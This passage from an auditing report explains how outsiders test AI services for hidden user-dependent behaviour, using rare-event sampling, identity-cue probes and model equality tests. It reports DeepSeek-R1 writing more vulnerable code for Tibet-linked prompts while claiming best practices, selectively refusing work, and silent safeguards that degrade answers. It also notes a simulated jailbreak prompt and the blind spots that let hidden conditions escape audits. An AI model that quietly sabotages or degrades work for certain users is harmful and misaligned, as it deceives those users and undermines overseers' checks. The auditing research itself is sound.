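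These rules are public, but they complicate an audit of code security. An auditor has to know whether each test account has Daybreak access and whether it is under extra checks. The audit itself may also lead OpenAI's systems to treat two accounts differently, if one sends hundreds of requests about database attacks and the other sends few.

### How many organizations an auditor would need

Suppose Anthropic had never mentioned the Fable 5 safeguard, and an auditor had tried to find it by examining organizations at random. If a fraction p of organizations is affected, each random choice misses them with probability 1 − p, and n choices all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the auditor needs that probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives

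n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

At Anthropic's upper figure of 0.1 percent, the auditor needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 2,995 organizations, for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected organization. If the auditor recognizes an affected organization only 20 percent of the time, the chance of finding one drops from 0.001 to 0.0002 per organization, and the number needed rises to about 14,980.

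| Organizations affected | Chance of recognizing an affected one | Organizations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 20% | about 14,980 |
| 0.05% | 100% | 5,990 |
| 0.05% | 20% | about 29,960 |

The 20 percent is only an illustration, but there is reason to expect a low figure. If the affected organizations made up 0.1 percent of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, the 0.03 percent of all traffic that was affected would be about 30 percent of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would be only about 3 percent. The auditor would then have to spot a few weakened answers among many normal ones, from a model whose answers vary anyway.

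False alarms make the task harder. In a sample of 14,980 organizations, about 15 would be affected and the auditor would recognize about three. If 1 percent of the unaffected organizations looked suspicious because of bad luck or badly written prompts, there would be about 150 false alarms. The auditor would need a more precise follow-up test, such as a statistical comparison of outputs, to tell the real cases from the false alarms.

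The 3/n limit given earlier for random combinations of users and requests comes from the same formula. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that a clean result leaves plausible. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 2.996/n. Statisticians round this to 3/n and call it the rule of three.

If 3,000 perfect checks found no downgrades, the upper limit on the downgrade rate would still be 0.1 percent, which is Anthropic's own figure. If each check had only a 20 percent chance of recognizing a downgrade, the limit would be 0.5 percent, and the audit could easily miss a downgrade as rare as Anthropic's.

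### Why volunteers are not a random sample

All of these numbers depend on every organization being equally likely to enter the sample. To sample that way, an auditor needs a list of customers, and normally only the provider has one. In practice, an outside auditor would have to ask for volunteers.

Volunteers' reasons for taking part may be related to what the auditor wants to measure. A company secretly using Claude to build a competing model would be breaking Anthropic's terms, so it would be very unlikely to give its requests to an auditor. Even a legitimate AI developer might refuse, to protect trade secrets. If affected organizations were one tenth as likely to volunteer as the rest, they would make up about 0.01 percent of the volunteers, and the auditor would need almost 30,000 volunteers even with perfect recognition. If affected organizations never volunteered, no number of volunteers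 would be enough.

The bias can also run the other way, because people who already suspect a downgrade are more eager to take part. This makes a hidden condition easier to find, but it also makes it easy to overestimate how often the condition applies. For example, the complaints about Codex show that false flags happened, but they can't be used to estimate the share of users affected.

A self-selected user can be enough to prove that a condition exists. The person who posted on Hacker News needed no sample, because the wrong model's name appeared in one log entry. Fable 5 users had no equivalent evidence to look for.

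### What disclosure contributed

The public learned about the Fable 5 safeguard because Anthropic described it in the system card. The protest that Goldman reports began with that description, not with anyone catching a weakened answer, and Anthropic backed down a day after the release. An auditor could not have recruited thousands of organizations in that time.

Auditors also learned from the disclosure which topics to test, so they could have written their own requests about pretraining pipelines and sent them from a single account, without searching for a rare organization. They would still have needed a baseline and enough repeats to measure the effect.

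A user noticed the change in Codex, but they had only a suspicion until the model name in OpenAI's own response provided evidence.

All of this relied on the companies' willingness to disclose it, and a provider that wanted to favor or harm particular users would have no reason to do so. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the reversal. Users can now see a notice when Fable 5 hands a request to Opus, but the absence of a notice doesn't prove that they got a full-strength answer. Without a disclosure, auditors have to guess which requests and kinds of user to test.

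## Probing with identity cues: DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive groups

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, by asking it for the same pieces of code on behalf of different organizations. Some of these were linked to places and groups that the Chinese Communist Party treats as politically sensitive. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that security flaws became more common when the prompt mentioned sensitive subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

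DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, so CrowdStrike could test the model directly, without any filters that DeepSeek may run in its app or API. Any difference therefore came from the weights. The method needs only black-box access, so an auditor could use it on a closed model.

### How CrowdStrike built the test

The test used matched-pair probes. The researchers kept the coding task the same and added a phrase, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", to the end of the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The phrase had no bearing on the task, so an unbiased model should have written equally secure code with or without it.

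CrowdStrike built most of the phrases by combining entries from two lists. One had 12 entries for the kind of organization, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system. The other had nine for the place or group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement banned in China. Each list included a blank entry, and together they gave 108 combinations. Another 13 phrases named specific organizations, starting with CrowdStrike itself, for a total of 121.

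The researchers combined each of the 121 wordings with 50 coding tasks from ten areas, such as database access and cryptography, and ran every combination five times because a model's answers vary. This gave them 250 answers per wording and 30,250 per model.

A second language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules, and compared with those scores, the model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its error rate was therefore about as large as the differences CrowdStrike was looking for. Errors that affect all prompt wordings equally tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. But the model could have created a false difference if, for example, it rated code for a Falun Gong website as less secure because the code mentioned the movement.

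### What CrowdStrike found

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2 percent of the time when the added phrase described an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase was 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike calls it an increase of almost 50 percent, which is relative to the starting rate.

In one published example, the researchers asked R1 for code to process PayPal payments. The code was secure when the prompt gave no context. When the prompt said the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled customers' data unsafely and produced a program that wasn't valid PHP, yet described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". The example shows the kind of harm at stake, but two single answers could easily differ this much by chance.

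R1 also refused 45 percent of coding requests for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them. CrowdStrike could read the reasoning that R1 wrote before each answer. In some refused cases, the reasoning included a note that the group was sensitive and a detailed plan for the code, but R1 then replied with a one-line apology. Users can see a refusal and go elsewhere, but they may not notice a flaw in working code.

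For comparison, CrowdStrike reports on two open Western models and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The smaller model showed much the same pattern as R1, often more strongly. For the Western models, CrowdStrike published the rate of vulnerable code only for prompts without added phrases, so readers can't check whether mentioning Tibet made those models' code worse too.

### Is 27.2 percent really different from 19 percent?

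CrowdStrike says that several phrases produced statistically significant differences. It doesn't name the test it used, give the number of flawed answers for each wording, or mention any correction for multiple comparisons. A rough check is still possible if the judge scored all 250 answers for each wording. The published rate fits that assumption, since 27.2 percent of 250 is exactly 68.

The usual test for two proportions divides the difference by its standard error:

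z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ is 0.272, p₂ is 0.19, both sample sizes are 250, and p is the overall rate of 0.231. The standard error is 0.0377 and z is about 2.2, giving a p-value of 0.03. If the phrase had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3 percent of such comparisons.

That would pass the usual 5 percent threshold if CrowdStrike had tested only one phrase. But it tested 121 wordings, one of them the baseline, which makes 120 comparisons. Even if no phrase had any effect, about six comparisons would pass by chance, and a striking result picked out for publication could easily be one of those six.

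The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Dividing 0.05 by 120 or 121 gives about 0.0004, and the p-value for the Tibet result is about 70 times that. For the result to pass, R1 would have had to write vulnerable code about 33 percent of the time.

Two other corrections are less strict. Holm's method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05/(m − i + 1), stopping at the first failure. A p-value of 0.03 could pass only if it was the largest of the 120 and all the others had passed. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. Under this method, a p-value of 0.03 would pass only if at least 72 of the 120 comparisons passed.

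A closer baseline weakens the result further. The Tibet wording adds both an industrial control system and a place to the wording behind the 19 percent baseline. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which covered earlier figures from CrowdStrike's research, gives a rate of 22.8 percent for industrial control systems with no group or place named. Compared with that rate, the increase is only 4.4 points and the p-value is about 0.26, so chance could easily explain it.

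The same article gives a much higher rate, 42.1 percent, for Islamic State. R1 refused 61 percent of requests for that group, so only about 98 answers may have been left to score. Even so, the p-value for the difference from 22.8 percent would be about 0.0003, just below the corrected threshold. But refusals can leave the two sets of answers covering different tasks. If R1 refused the easier tasks more often, the remaining code would have had more flaws for that reason alone.

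CrowdStrike may also have better evidence about Tibet than its headline figure. The 12 wordings that mention Tibet produced 3,000 answers, and the same 12 contexts with no place or group produced another 3,000. If the researchers compared these totals for each of the eight places and groups, they needed to correct for only eight comparisons, and a gap of about three percentage points would have been statistically significant. Their general statement about Tibet could therefore be right, even though the result for the single wording they highlighted is unconvincing. Outsiders would need the counts for each wording and task to settle this.

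An auditor who finds a suspicious wording can also retest it alone on fresh answers, without correcting for multiple comparisons. About 410 answers for each of the two wordings would give an 80 percent chance of confirming a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike would have needed about 1,010 per wording to have the same chance of detecting that rise in its original search with the Bonferroni correction.

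### Attempts to repeat the finding

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes a small replication with two of CrowdStrike's trigger phrases and a control. It used 20 tasks with five runs each, and found no noticeable difference. Nor did a second experiment, which ran 282 prompts from an existing security benchmark and checked the code with conventional scanning software instead of a language model.

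This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per phrase, an ordinary test would detect a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent only about 28 percent of the time. The judge in the first experiment also rated about 85 percent of the control answers as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to make them worse. gersonkroiz cautioned that CrowdStrike had omitted many details of its design and that the failure to replicate might come from differences in approach.

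The consulting firm Booz Allen tested newer models in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), found that the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 percent when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency. Two other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, showed increases of 20 percent or less. A fourth, Kimi K2.5, showed no change, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code for the agency.

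These figures come from a single task, building an administrators' console, and Booz Allen repeated each scenario at most 15 times. Across the whole project, it scored 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, spread over five models and 27 trigger phrases. The firm also has a commercial interest in the subject. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services, and in its report the firm urges the US government to ban the Chinese models it tested.

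Some of Booz Allen's other comparisons were not matched pairs. In one set, the neutral prompt told the model that it was a senior software engineer and should build the project. The American prompt described a defense contractor but also required the code to pass a rigorous security review, so any difference in the answers could have come from the nationality or the extra security instructions.

Its test of refusals was better designed because the researchers paired tasks about China with nearly identical ones about Russia, such as tools for detecting each country's government hackers. A model that avoids military or intelligence work in general should refuse both, while one that protects China should refuse only the China version. However, the results are hard to interpret. Booz Allen writes in its technical appendix that every Chinese model refused the China version in all cases, but a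 chart in the same document shows average refusal rates of 8 to 80 percent for those models on China-related tasks.

Ordinary identities may affect code less than politically charged ones. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 1,000 programming puzzles. They described the user as a man, woman or non-binary person from Brazil, India or Spain, with one or seven years' experience. They found no consistent pattern in security flaws across the 18 combinations. But programming puzzles rarely involve passwords or databases, so the code had few opportunities for such flaws.

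The programs did differ in whether they worked. Gemini's success rate fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points when the prompt described the user, while GPT-OSS's rose by 3.4 to 5.7 points for all 18 descriptions. Since even opposite descriptions raised GPT-OSS's success rate, the cause was probably the presence of a description, not its content. A prompt with no identity cue is therefore a poor control. Testers should compare "based in Tibet" with another phrase of the same form, such as "based in the USA", which CrowdStrike included in its list.

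### Different cues for the same identity

CrowdStrike stated the identity outright. Real users often reveal theirs indirectly, through a name or something they said earlier. Two papers from January 2026 found that the choice of cue can change the result.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signaled the user's race (Black or white) or gender (male or female) through a first name, an explicit label or a history of earlier conversations. For race, they also rewrote requests in African American Vernacular English. The correct advice never depended on race or gender.

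The team tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which racial group got more favorable answers, by more than chance would explain. The count was also eight for gender. When the team used the direction that most cues agreed on as the reference, an audit with only one cue would have contradicted it in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. The majority could itself be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement more than error.

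Models don't recognize every cue. When asked to infer the race of users with Black identity cues, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99.3 percent of the time for explicit labels, between 8.6 and 35.6 percent for names, depending on the list they came from, and below 2 percent for conversation histories. If an auditor finds no difference with names, the model may therefore have just missed the cue. Cues also change more than the user's apparent identity. A conversation history makes the prompt longer and introduces new topics, and a change of dialect changes the wording of the request itself.

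*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues for age, gender and race across seven models, with 10.5 million responses. In one example, Gemma-3-27B answered yes to a health question when it had no information about the user and when the prompt gave a man's name, but no when the prompt said the user was male.

Weeber and colleagues looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and personal characteristic. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences in one combination, and real people's conversation histories did so in nine. When the user's message stated the characteristic directly, 20 combinations showed significant differences. They suggest that models may take such a statement as a request for a personalized answer. They ran 144 of these tests at the 1 percent level, so one or two would be significant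 by chance, and the single result for names may be one of them.

Neither paper tested code or political groups, but their results affect how far CrowdStrike's finding generalizes. A company could plausibly name its business and location in a coding assistant's system prompt. An individual programmer in Tibet is more likely to reveal their location through file names, code comments or earlier chats, and R1 might respond to those cues differently or not at all. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting the results for each one separately instead of averaging them.

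### Language as a stand-in for region

Language is a cue that users give without meaning to. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analyzed 309,815 conversations in the 20 most common languages on its website. The researchers used Claude to label the values expressed in each answer, then grouped them into four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigor. Claude leaned furthest toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and toward rigor in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of its quality.

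Anthropic compared different people's conversations, not matched pairs, and adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Together the four scales account for only about 15 percent of the remaining variation. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that the labels came from Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. Anthropic checked the labels for language bias with 800 translated conversations but couldn't rule it out. It doesn't know what causes the differences but suspects uneven training data.

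Outsiders can translate a prompt and compare the answers, even though they can't read other people's conversations. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude in six languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did it with questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English, following an earlier study in which GPT models gave more pro-China answers when asked in Chinese.

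Language is only a rough guide to where someone lives. A programmer in São Paulo may write in English, and a Russian speaker may live in Berlin. Testers can separate the effects of language and location by keeping the language fixed and changing the country, for example by sending the same Spanish request with a stated location in Spain, Mexico or the United States.

### What text probes cannot settle

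Even a solid difference would not reveal its cause. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general. CrowdStrike suggests this could be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behavior in unrelated areas. The Washington think tank FDD (2025), by contrast, presented the findings as evidence of a growing threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage".

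Tom's Hardware lists other possible explanations raised by the Washington Post, including deliberate sabotage and a shortage of training material from places like Tibet. More probes could test whether a shortage is the cause. If it is, code for an equally obscure place with no political significance to Beijing, such as Bhutan, should be just as flawed. But deliberate sabotage and a side effect of political training can produce the same answers, in which case probes can't tell them apart. Evidence of intent would have to come from DeepSeek's training data or internal records.

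Probes also test only the cues someone thought to include. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases in a Chinese model were fairly easy to anticipate. An auditor of another company's model may have no comparable list of cues to start from.

Changing a prompt's wording cannot test whether a model's behavior depends on the account record or IP address. To test that, an auditor has to send the same text from different accounts or IP addresses and compare the responses.

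## Comparing what two accounts are served: model equality tests

A programmer in Brazil and one in Germany learn little by comparing single answers, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If each collects many answers to the same prompts, they can check whether answers differ more between the two collections than within each one. A model equality test turns that comparison into a p-value. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with black-box access.

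Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) named the problem in *Model Equality Testing*. They wanted to know whether companies that rent out Meta's open Llama models run the weights Meta published. A company can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits, and customers would see only slightly different answers.

### How the test works

The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects several answers to each one from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same settings. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source.

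The test then scores how similar pairs of answers are, using a function called a kernel. The team's preferred choice, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

Answers to different prompts score zero. From these scores the test calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions P and Q:

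MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

E stands for an average, p and p′ are separate answers from the first source, and q and q′ are separate answers from the second. If both sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The MMD is positive when answers tend to resemble others from their own source more than answers from the other source.

An MMD estimate from a limited sample will seldom be exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large it could get by chance. A permutation test pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the one between the two accounts.

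### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for three colors, and each of two accounts sends it three times.

| Account A | Account B |
|---|---|
| red blue green | blue red green |
| red blue yellow | blue red yellow |
| red green blue | blue green red |

Within account A, the three pairs of answers match at 2, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 4/3. Account B has the same average. Of the nine pairs with one answer from each account, three match at one position and six at none, an average of 1/3. The MMD is therefore 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2.

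There are 20 ways to split six answers into two groups of three. Only the real split and the same split with the labels A and B swapped give an MMD of 2 or more, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. The accounts look plainly different, but 0.1 is the smallest p-value that three answers from each can give. With four answers from each there are 70 splits, and the p-value could fall to 2/70, or about 0.03.

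The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose account A answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal odds, while account B answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal odds. At each position, both accounts have "yes" half the time, so the MMD is exactly zero, even though they never give the same answer. Some other kernels can detect every difference given enough data, but Gao and colleagues found that these usually did worse with small samples.

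### What the test found in commercial services

In simulations, the test's median power to detect quantized and watermarked models was 77.4 percent. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text.) The test's false alarm rate was between 4 and 7 percent, close to the intended 5. But power varied greatly between models. The test always caught an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B but caught an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8 percent of the time.

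The team then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a model as offered by one provider) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a standard 16-bit version in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

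Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the team didn't share the results with any of the providers before publication.

### One ordinary-looking query per prompt

Sending 25 prompts ten times each creates a pattern that a dishonest provider could recognize. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. Most of the prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations, so the requests looked like normal traffic.

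The auditor's own copy of the model does the repetition. It writes 100 answers to each prompt, and the auditor scores every answer by how unexpected its words are to that copy. The service's answer then gets a rank among the 100:

r = (number of copies' answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over n prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from that:

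ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. A large ω² means the service's answers are too typical, too unusual or otherwise unlike the copy's.

The team simulated providers that secretly added a jailbreak to some requests. The jailbreak was a system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank test beat the MMD test in all six cases. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

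Zhu and colleagues also found that the MMD test always falsely flagged one company's Mistral endpoint, because the company's API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the team restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint 21 percent of the time.

The rank test can't compare accounts on a closed model, because the auditor needs a local copy to calculate the scores.

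### Stable answers at the edge of a model's knowledge

KBF, the test by Fang and colleagues, works on closed models because it compares a reseller with the developer's official API and needs no local copy. The auditor first asks the official model for obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and keeps the questions that the model answers consistently. A consistently wrong answer is also useful, because another model is less likely to make the same mistake. Questions about well-known facts are less useful because most models give the same answer, and so are questions about very obscure facts, because the official model's answers vary.

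The auditor then asks the official model the chosen questions again to see how often its answers change, and calculates a cautious upper limit p₀ for that rate, with 99 percent confidence. If the reseller gives n usable answers and k of them don't match, the p-value is

P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀.

The official Claude Sonnet 4.6 model changed its answer to about three of the 224 questions. That makes p₀ about 4.4 percent, so an honest reseller should give no more than about ten mismatches on average. One reseller gave about 30, which would happen less than once in a million audits if its true rate were 4.4 percent.

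Across 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions where the replacement was in the same or a cheaper price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 controls that compared a model with itself. It detected only 72 of 85 substitutions where the replacement was more expensive, because a stronger model can often answer the same factual questions as the weaker one. An auditor who suspects that some accounts secretly get a better model should therefore build questions from each account in turn.

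The 95 percent detection rate with 15 percent of traffic substituted was the best result among eight pairs of models. To be detected at that rate, cheap substitutes had to handle 15 to 34 percent of requests, and substitutes of similar quality 22 to 55 percent. The team calculated these figures by mixing stored answers, with two rounds of questions per audit.

In the field, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. The flagged endpoints were on six reseller platforms, and six of the seven sold Claude models. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. Customers of the same platform could thus get different answers under the same model name, depending on what they paid. The test can't show why, and Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate further.

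### Different model or different instructions?

Fang and colleagues also ran both tests while changing the system prompt, the temperature or the background documents supplied to the model. In 30 trials where the model itself stayed the same, KBF raised no alarms and the MMD test raised 29.

They count those 29 as false positives, which makes sense if the goal is only to identify which model is running. But a new system prompt changes the distribution of answers, which is what the MMD test checks for. The MMD test might therefore catch a hidden instruction to write careless code, which KBF would probably miss. An auditor looking for hidden user-conditional behavior should run both.

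A third option is to test directly for different instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method by Levin and colleagues that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It averages the lists for each service and measures the angle between the averages. To compute the p-value, it shuffles answers only among those to the same prompt, which is a sensible precaution for the MMD test too.

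### From a reference copy to a second account

To test whether a provider serves two accounts differently, the auditor can collect one set of answers from account A and the other from account B. The MMD formula stays the same, and the auditor doesn't need the weights or a trusted copy of the model. The test doesn't show whether the provider runs the model it advertises, because a provider that serves both accounts the same inferior substitute would still pass.

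Researchers studied this kind of comparison on search engines and online advertising long before chatbots. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved that no method can detect a website's use of personal data with certainty from black-box access alone. They also proved that whether information about a person affects an output is a causal question, so auditors can use the standard tool for such questions, the randomized experiment.

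Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 answers from one Brazilian account and 1,000 from one German account, and shuffling the answers between them gives a tiny p-value. The two accounts do get different treatment, but the reason might be that one of them is in an A/B test. To learn whether the country matters, the auditor needs several accounts per country and should shuffle whole accounts between the groups rather than individual answers. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) used this design for Google ads, assigning simulated users at random to different activities.

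The arithmetic from the color example then applies to accounts. With three accounts per country, the p-value can't fall below 0.1, no matter how many answers each account collects. With five per country, there are 252 ways to split the accounts into two equal groups, so the p-value can fall as low as 0.008.

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) shows how to separate personalization from other causes of differing search results. Every experiment included a control account set up exactly like one of the others. Any difference between those two accounts' results had to be noise, so the team counted only larger differences as personalization. All accounts searched for the same thing at the same moment, and every search went to the same Google data center. The team waited 11 minutes between searches because someone who had just looked up "hawaii"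 got Hawaiian branches of the next shop they searched for.

For an AI model, an audit of whether location matters could go as follows:

1. Open ten new accounts with the same plan and the same details, and draw lots to decide which five will connect through Brazil and which five through Germany.
2. Choose the same model, client version and settings on all of them. Turn memory off and start a new chat for every request, so that earlier questions can't affect later answers.
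3. Send each prompt from all ten accounts within a few minutes, in random order, before moving on to the next prompt.
4. Compare accounts in the same country with each other to measure the noise.
5. Calculate the MMD between the two groups and get the p-value by shuffling accounts.

With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, this takes 2,500 requests. Connecting through another country changes only the IP address, so the test wouldn't detect behavior that depends on the payment card or phone number.

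### Innocent reasons for a difference

An A/B test that assigns each account to one version can make even twin accounts differ. Random assignment should usually spread the versions over both countries, so shuffling accounts allows for this variation. But if the company ran an experiment in only one country, it would produce a real difference between the countries, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the cause was a product trial or deliberate discrimination.

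Hardware is harder to control. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. "No" had a probability of 62 percent on one combination of chip and software and 44 percent on another, so the two systems gave opposite answers at temperature zero. Using only text, the team identified the chip and the serving software without error among 30 systems at temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.9, it identified the chip 58 percent of the time, versus 33 percent for guessing.

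Those prompts were chosen to expose small numerical differences, and ordinary prompts are less sensitive. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two kinds of Nvidia chip, the rank test detected a difference in 6 to 9 percent of trials and the MMD test in 8 to 14 percent, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. A small audit will therefore seldom detect a difference in hardware. A very large one might, and if Brazilian and German requests go to different data centers, the auditor cannot put both groups on the same machines.

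Silent updates can distort the comparison when the auditor collects one group's answers before the other's. Fang and colleagues report that the share of KBF questions on which GLM-5 disagreed with its own earlier answers rose from 4.2 to 16.5 percent in about six months. Alternating requests among all accounts mostly solves this problem, because an update then reaches both groups at the same point in the audit, unless the company introduces it in one region first.

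An auditor can also watch for model updates during the audit. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and track the probabilities the API reports for it. This method can reveal a change as small as one step of further training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, but it only works if the API reports probabilities. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed OpenAI's API as returning them for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic's as returning none.

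### An equivalence margin for whole answers

An auditor who wants to show that a provider treats two accounts alike needs an equivalence test. It also allows for harmless differences, such as those caused by running the model on different chips, that an ordinary test would detect with a large enough sample. The earlier examples used a margin in percentage points, but here the margin must be a distance between two distributions of text.

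Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, provide such a test. It starts from the assumption that the distance is at least θ and tries to refute it. In one version, the auditor repeatedly resamples each account's answers to estimate how much the measured distance could be off by chance. If that allowance is η, the auditor declares the accounts equivalent when

√MMD + η < θ.

The square root is needed because Gao and colleagues define the MMD as a squared distance. Liu and Gandy also describe a version based on the normal distribution, which detects equivalence more easily but can declare it too often when θ is small.

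A distance between texts has no obvious meaning, so the auditor needs examples to choose θ. They could measure the distance between twin accounts, which is just noise. They could then use the API to add an instruction such as "don't bother checking user input" and measure how far that moves the answers. A useful θ lies above the first distance and below the second. If the noise is larger than the effect of the harmful instruction, this kernel can't distinguish the two with those prompts.

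Even with a well-chosen θ, the test measures differences in wording more than differences in harm. A missing security check may change only a few tokens, while a different commenting style changes hundreds. In Gao and colleagues' data, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how much their accuracy on coding problems differed. An auditor who cares about security should also run an equivalence test on the rate of security scanner findings.

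### What ordinary prompts miss

A model equality test covers only the prompts and accounts in the sample. The overall MMD is the average of each prompt's MMD. If a hidden condition affects one of 25 prompts, the overall signal is 1/25 as strong as the signal on that prompt, and random variation in the other 24 can easily hide it. If the condition affects none of the 25, there is no signal, however many answers the auditor collects.

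Suppose a provider weakened its answers for users in one country, but only on one rare topic. Accounts in that country would get the same distribution of answers as everyone else on every other topic. If the topic were as rare as the one that triggered the Fable 5 safeguard, which Anthropic put at 0.03 percent of traffic, a random set of 25 ordinary prompts would include an affected one less than 1 percent of the time.

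Occasional substitution is also hard to detect. If account B gets a substitute model for a share s of its answers, the MMD is s² times its value under full substitution, so when s is one fifth, the MMD is only 4 percent as large. This helps explain why the method did no better than chance at that share in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the MMD and rank tests check only whether answers fit a distribution, without fixing the random seed behind each answer.

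A difference in weights between accounts can be easier to find. When Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3 8B a little extra training on code, their test detected the change more than half the time using unrelated Wikipedia prompts. If a provider sent some accounts to a separately trained model, ordinary prompts might expose it. Ordinary prompts wouldn't expose a router or an added instruction that acts only on certain topics, or a trigger in weights that all accounts share.

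New accounts also differ from people's real accounts. In 2012 and 2013, Hannák and colleagues paid 200 people to run searches through their own Google accounts and attributed differences in 11.7 percent of results to personalization. When the team created artificial accounts and varied one feature at a time, only the IP address and being logged in had a measurable effect. Age, gender and simulated browsing histories had none, but the artificial accounts may have lacked whatever Google had learned about the real ones.

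## Mystery shoppers and volunteers: 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini

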